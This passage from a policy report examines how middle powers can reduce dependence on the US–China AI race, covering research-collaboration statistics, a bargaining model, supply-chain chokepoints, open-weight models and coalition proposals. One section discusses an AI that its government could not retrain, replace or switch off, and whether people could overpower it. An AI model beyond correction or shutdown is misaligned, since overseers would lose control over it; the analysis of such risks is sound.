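where the standard deviation measures how much the number varies across the random networks. If two countries would be expected to write 100 papers together, with a standard deviation of 20, and they actually write 150, then z is 2.5. Gallo and colleagues call a research partnership significant if its average z from 2017 to 2021 is above 2.

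By this test, the United States had significant partnerships with 46 countries and China with 17, mostly neighbours and countries with long-standing friendly ties, such as Pakistan. US and Chinese researchers wrote more papers together than researchers from any other pair of countries, but fewer than expected from the random networks, and the shortfall grew between 2000 and 2021.

The study then followed the 30 countries that publish the most AI research and grouped them by how their ties changed over those years.

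| Direction of change | Countries |
|---|---|
| Closer to the US, further from China | Britain, Germany |
| Closer to both | France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan, Israel |
| Closer to China, further from the US | India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan |
| Closer to China, no clear trend with the US | Australia, Brazil, Russia, Spain and others |

To measure how far a country moved, the researchers combined the change in its z for joint papers with the change in its z for citations:

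v = √[(change in z for papers)² + (change in z for citations)²]

A country whose scores rose by 1.5 and 2 would have a v of 2.5. The study calls a v below 2 slow, 2 to 3 moderately fast, and 3 or more fast. These changes took place over 21 years, so even a "fast" shift can be gradual. They also measure how unusual a tie has become compared with chance, not how many more papers it produced.

The main groups remained when Gallo and colleagues changed the method for generating random networks, but the results for some countries changed. Under the new method, Australia joined the group drawing closer to both powers, and Russia appeared to be moving away from the United States. Britain's and Germany's movement towards the United States now appeared fast.

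India moved sharply away from the United States, but the two countries still wrote significantly more papers together than expected. China was gaining ground from a much narrower base, so the study's description of two "spheres of influence" probably overstates how divided AI research had become by 2021.

The data are old for a question about the current race, since they end before the American chip controls of 2022, the release of ChatGPT and the rise of DeepSeek. They also miss most of what the leading companies now do, because those companies publish little about their best models.

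Research ties don't reliably show which country people want to lead. Taiwan and India both have strong reasons to fear a Chinese lead, but researchers in both shifted their ties away from the United States and towards China. They may have wanted good co-authors, Chinese funding or colleagues who spoke their language, but the study didn't cover motives. Japanese researchers' ties with China strengthened faster than those with the United States, though almost nobody in Japan trusts Beijing to regulate AI.

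## What can outside countries do to depend less on who wins?

An outside country can depend less on the winner by having an alternative to the winner's AI or by controlling something the winner needs. Most countries can afford a modest alternative, such as running open-weight models on their own computers, but very few control anything the winner couldn't do without.

### What a country can demand

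Suppose, with invented numbers, that American AI is the best available and is worth 100 points a year to a country, before payment. Chinese AI would leave the country with 70 points after payment, so it would give Washington at most 30 points' worth of money, minerals or political favours for American AI. If the country and Washington split the gain from a deal evenly, the country gives up 15 points and keeps 85.

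If China then falls far behind, its offer might leave the country with only 30 points. That leaves 70 points to split, so the country pays 35 and keeps 65. American AI is as good as before, but the country is 20 points worse off because its alternative is worse. The same would happen if China clearly won and American AI became the weak alternative.

A country keeps more if it makes something the leader needs. In general, it keeps (V + A + H) / 2, where V is the value of the best AI, A is what the country would have with its next-best option, and H is what the leader would lose if the country stopped supplying it.

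| Situation | V | A | H | Country keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close race | 100 | 70 | 0 | 85 |
| Clear winner | 100 | 30 | 0 | 65 |
| Clear winner, country runs a good open model | 100 | 50 | 0 | 75 |
| Clear winner, country makes a vital part | 100 | 30 | 40 | 85 |

An even split is generous to the country, because a superpower can usually wait longer for a deal.

### Four possible futures

The value of each strategy depends on how AI develops. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, 2026) describes four possible futures, based on how fast the best models improve and how large their advantage is over open or cheap alternatives, which it calls the frontier premium. The four futures are Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage.

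In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the premium is large. A few labs pull ahead by using enormous amounts of compute, keeping their methods secret and stopping rivals from distilling their models, while export controls hold China back. Washington can then restrict access to the best systems, and has a reason to do so because they have military uses. For some middle powers, the best strategy may be to hold a place in the supply chain that makes the United States reluctant to cut them off.

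The bargaining example suggests that if the premium is small, every country has a good alternative and so gains most from adopting AI quickly. Fast progress makes that harder, because firms and ministries have to change as quickly as the models do. If the premium is large but progress is slow, a country would have more time to negotiate access or build what it lacks.

Winter-Levy and colleagues think chokepoints are valuable in almost every future, and most valuable where AI threatens middle powers most. In the example's terms, H matters most when A is low. But a country has to start building them before it knows which future it will face. Taiwan invested in semiconductors in the early 1980s, long before chatbots created demand for chips.

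### Holding a chokepoint

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index to measure how concentrated each step of the AI supply chain is. The index adds up the squares of the suppliers' percentage market shares, so a market with one supplier scores 100², or 10,000. US competition authorities treat a market that scores above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

| Step | Score | Main suppliers |
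|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | about 1,150 | About a dozen companies |
| Fast memory for AI chips | 4,174 | Two South Korean companies and one American |
| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 | TSMC, Taiwan |
| Gallium production | about 9,800 | China |
| Most advanced lithography | 10,000 | ASML, the Netherlands |

These suppliers are powerful because they can stop deliveries. Raising prices would matter much less. If a part makes up 2% of a chip's cost, doubling the part's price adds only 2% to the cost of the chip, but the chip can't be made without the part.

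So far, governments have got less from these positions than the scores suggest. After the United States restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China in 2022, South Korea obtained waivers for Samsung's and SK Hynix's factories there. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) reports that the waivers gave the companies time to adjust, but that in mid-2025 the Trump administration signalled it might revoke them. The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models affected South Korean and Dutch citizens even though South Korea makes memory chips and the Netherlands makes lithography machines.

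A country that controls one chokepoint still depends on others, as *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out. American export rules also cover some equipment that foreign companies make with American technology. Washington can switch off a hosted model within hours, whereas a chip factory that can't buy new lithography machines can keep using the ones it has.

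Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) advises Europe, Japan and South Korea not to use their chokepoints to apply pressure. Washington could respond with conditions on chip sales, tariffs on semiconductors or threats to security ties. The advice is good for ordinary disputes, and a chokepoint can be useful even if nobody mentions it, because American officials know what they would lose. But it will deter them only if they think the holder might use it in an emergency, and a country that relies on American troops may struggle to convince them that it would.

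New chokepoints are expensive to create and hard to predict. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) describes four approaches for middle powers: specialise, align with one power, share with other countries, or hedge. Countries that specialise should concentrate on one or two areas and be able to block foreign takeovers. The paper cites Britain's decision to let Google buy DeepMind for over $500 million in 2014 as a warning.

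Countries with mineral deposits may find it easier to gain leverage, by refining what they mine. Akimitsu found that, for every mineral with reported reserves, the deposits were less concentrated than the refining. Gallium, for example, is a by-product of processing aluminium ores, which many countries have. A government that built a refinery would have something to offer both the US and China, though each new refinery would also reduce the leverage that comes from controlling refining.

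### Running open models at home

Open-weight models on domestic machines raise the value of a country's alternative without requiring anything from the leader. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, give rough costs for what a country without a frontier developer can realistically buy:

| What the country gets | Rough cost |
|---|---|
| Machines to run models for government and critical services | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
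| An open model adapted to national languages or needs | Under $10 million per model |
| Staff to test, adapt and operate models | Tens of millions of dollars a year |
| Legal control over data and the power to audit systems | Modest |

Running an open model is harder than downloading its weights. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3, which would cost about $1.3 million at an assumed $20,000 each, and a national service would need many such installations. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep their own copies of the weights, because Washington has considered restricting Chinese open models and could close the websites that distribute them. They also recommend using two suppliers from different countries, with an open model as backup, and regularly practising the switch.

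The backup is weakest in cyber defence. British and American government testers found that Kimi K3 got all the way through a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so in six or seven. In another test, it failed to run its own code on any of 41 targets, while the best closed models averaged about 20. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so paying customers would see a smaller gap. Much defensive work, such as sorting logs and deciding which flaws to fix first, doesn't need the best model.

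For most countries, this strategy is the best value. It lets hospitals and ministries keep using AI, though a worse version, if the country is cut off from the most advanced models. It doesn't secure access to those models.

### Building a national model

Almost no outside country can train a frontier model at home. The cost of the largest training runs has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and if that trend continues, a single run will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3–5 billion and needs 130–180 megawatts of power. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer, which a group of British companies is using to build a national model, draws about five megawatts.

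A determined state could still build a model as capable as last year's leading ones, because better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of ability roughly every eight months. But it can usually download a similar model for free. Building its own makes more sense if the government doesn't trust foreign models for military work, or if companies neglect the country's languages. India's Sarvam models, for instance, are trained on Indian languages for use in health and education.

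National programmes often replace one kind of dependence with another. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index in which about 70% of national AI projects had a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners were American. Japan's Noetra plans to train its models on about 27,500 Nvidia chips, according to Brookings. Washington could block sales of the chips Noetra would need for later models, though it couldn't switch off the ones already trained.

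### Pooling resources

Several countries together could afford much more, and advocates of pooling resources usually cite two European precedents. Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* points to Airbus, which let European countries compete with American aircraft makers, and CERN, the particle physics laboratory whose members share the cost of machines that none could easily build alone.

Neither CERN nor Airbus is a close match for frontier AI, because an AI model can fall behind within months. Nobody loses much if CERN's results arrive five years late, and Airbus took about three decades to catch up with Boeing.

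Brookings proposes a less ambitious plan called "modular sovereignty". Europe, Japan and South Korea would share computing, large training runs and testing, but each would decide how to use the results. They would concentrate on AI for physical systems such as power grids, hospitals and railways. China is already strong in robotics and would be hard to undercut, but buyers of these systems may refuse a Chinese supplier regardless of price.

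Even this would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years. In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven AI "gigafactories". The plan includes up to €10 billion of public money, and the Commission hopes private investors will add at least €20 billion. Five American companies may spend over $700 billion on data centres and other investment in 2026.

Brookings therefore wants governments to buy jointly developed systems. Public authorities in the EU spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, services and construction. If they committed 1% of that to these systems, that would provide €20 billion a year, twice the public money in the gigafactory tender. Binding orders helped Airbus because it could borrow against them. Gaia-X, a European project to build a shared cloud, had no such orders, little capital and nobody responsible for delivering a product. It never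 produced a rival to the American cloud companies.

The proposal is strong on how to pay for AI but weaker on timing. The first gigafactories probably won't open until mid-2028, and Noetra doesn't expect its main robotics model until around 2030. If AI takes over AI research before then and the leader pulls away, as *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* predicts, the coalition would be too late to compete at the frontier, though its factories might still be useful.

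A full frontier project would face more American opposition. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) thinks the likeliest members are the EU, Canada and Australia, because Britain, Japan and South Korea depend too much on Washington. The United States could break up the group by offering one member a better deal, such as large data centres and an exemption from export controls. To prevent this, Leicht proposes that members commit most of their money, staff and computing power in advance, so that they would gain little by leaving. But Leicht told Reed (2026) in an interview that the project probably wouldn't happen.

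Washington might object even to a modest coalition. Brookings notes that the phrase "duplicative initiatives" in the State Department's draft letter could cover a project among American allies.

### Acting as a trusted go-between

The United States and China have trouble checking what each other is doing with AI, and a third country that both trusted could do some of the checking. Tran argues that this role becomes more valuable because even developers can't fully explain how their models work. Regulators approve drugs without knowing exactly how the drugs work, because they trust the trials. A state with respected auditors could similarly test AI models in a way that both countries trust.

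Singapore has come closest to not depending on who wins. It has had a published framework for governing AI since 2019, runs certification schemes and works with American, Chinese and European partners. India has more influence than Singapore over what countries negotiate about. When it hosted the G20 summit in 2023, it moved the discussion of AI from security towards development.

These are diplomatic achievements, but they fall far short of inspecting a frontier lab. None of Tran's examples involves Washington and Beijing letting a third country verify a promise they had made to each other. Britain has more technical experience through its AI Security Institute, but the institute tested Kimi K3 jointly with the US government, so Beijing is unlikely to see Britain as neutral.

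Building the skills to test AI models costs tens of millions of dollars a year, which makes this one of the cheaper strategies. It helps a country bargain only if the US and China agree to limits that need inspectors. Until then, the same testers can tell their own government which foreign models are safe to use.

### Trading support for access

A country can also align with one side and ask for guarantees in return. Chatham House thinks alignment suits countries with acute security threats or little technical capacity. It recommends written terms that specify what each party owes and when either may suspend the deal. The best time to ask for guarantees is before aligning, when the country still has concessions to offer. G42, for example, could offer to give up its Huawei equipment only once.

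Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought has proposed a more ambitious version for Britain, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Davidson expects American companies to build superintelligence first, but thinks the contest with China is uncertain enough that the United States needs its allies.

In the first stage, allies would support the United States and insist on the same commercial access to AI as American companies, and comparable access for their armed forces. They could host data centres in exchange for guaranteed access, buy large stakes in AI companies, and use so much AI that cutting them off would be costly. If AI's value also depends on factories and expertise outside the United States, access might be enough to keep allies prosperous. They would also build ties with China, so they could credibly threaten to sell it chips and chipmaking equipment instead.

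The second stage is a backup in case the United States pulls far ahead anyway. Allies would first ask for a pause, then demand that any superintelligence be built to refuse to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. The United States could still become much richer than other countries, but it couldn't use its AI to conquer them.

The first stage follows the logic of the bargaining example by trying to raise both A and H. Its weakest part is the threat to turn to China. Taiwan can't plausibly threaten to arm a government that claims its territory, and Japan would find it almost as hard. The threat is more believable from the Netherlands, but American troops help defend it too. Davidson concedes that the idea is far outside what politicians would now consider.

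Heavy use of American AI could also weaken an ally. *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (Caffarra, 2026) argues that tying European industry to American labs would deepen the labs' hold over Europe. The formula shows when that is right. Suppose heavy use adds 5 points to what the leader would lose from a break but takes 20 points off the country's alternative, because its staff have forgotten how to work without American AI. The country comes out ahead only if American AI also becomes more than 15 points more valuable to it. That is possible, but the country would still be much worse off if it lost access.

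Davidson suggests letting allies destroy American data centres if Washington withdraws access, to stop it from breaking the deal once it has superintelligence. It is hard to imagine a US president agreeing to this. Allies that did so would also destroy the machines their own hospitals relied on, and might start a war with a much stronger country.

Davidson's own doubts are about the second stage. The promise would be binding only if the United States could not retrain the AI, replace it, switch it off or bomb the data centres it runs on. That would mean permanently giving an AI military and political power, which Americans might well consider insane. Besides checking how a company trained the AI, inspectors would have to judge whether people and other AI systems could ever overpower it, which Davidson compares to predicting the winner of a civil war.

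Smaller demands are more realistic. Davidson also wants allies to ask for the rules that developers give to AI systems used by the US government, and to argue that military AI should obey international law. An American government could accept both demands without giving up control, but it could also reverse them later. Allies should ask early, because they will have less to bargain with if the gap grows.

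### Pressing both powers to slow down

Outside countries could also try to make the race safer, whoever wins. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose that India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU require safety testing before release and independent audits for access to their combined markets, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). They want this group to agree on limits for frontier AI before the Geneva summit in June 2027.

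This plan doesn't require anyone to threaten an alliance, and some heads of American AI companies have already called for slower development. Foreign customers also provide a growing share of the American labs' revenue. But a sales ban wouldn't stop a lab from training stronger models for its own research, where a loss of control might begin. The countries imposing the ban would also get new models later, and each would be tempted to drop the ban if its competitors did.

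The plan would probably work better for getting companies to accept testing than for getting them to slow development. A company that wants to sell in India and Europe can afford an audit, but it is less likely to give up a lead it considers decisive.

### Countries with nothing to trade

The poorest states can use almost none of these strategies. Middle powers have working economies and bureaucracies that can use AI, as the Foundation for American Innovation points out, while the least developed countries often don't. In South Sudan and the Central African Republic, few people have electricity, and neither government could pay for a national model, influence chip prices or pressure an AI company by closing its market. Togo is better off, but $50 million of machines to run open models would cost about 0.5% of its annual national output.

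These countries can download a small open model, share computers with their neighbours and trade their votes at the UN for training or equipment. Beyond that, they depend on what others negotiate. Woodward and Rogoyski want the United States and China to publish their criteria for restricting AI. Rules that applied to every country would protect Togo as well as Japan. A guarantee for "trusted partners" would probably leave Togo out, since press reports named no African country among those given early access to Mythos.
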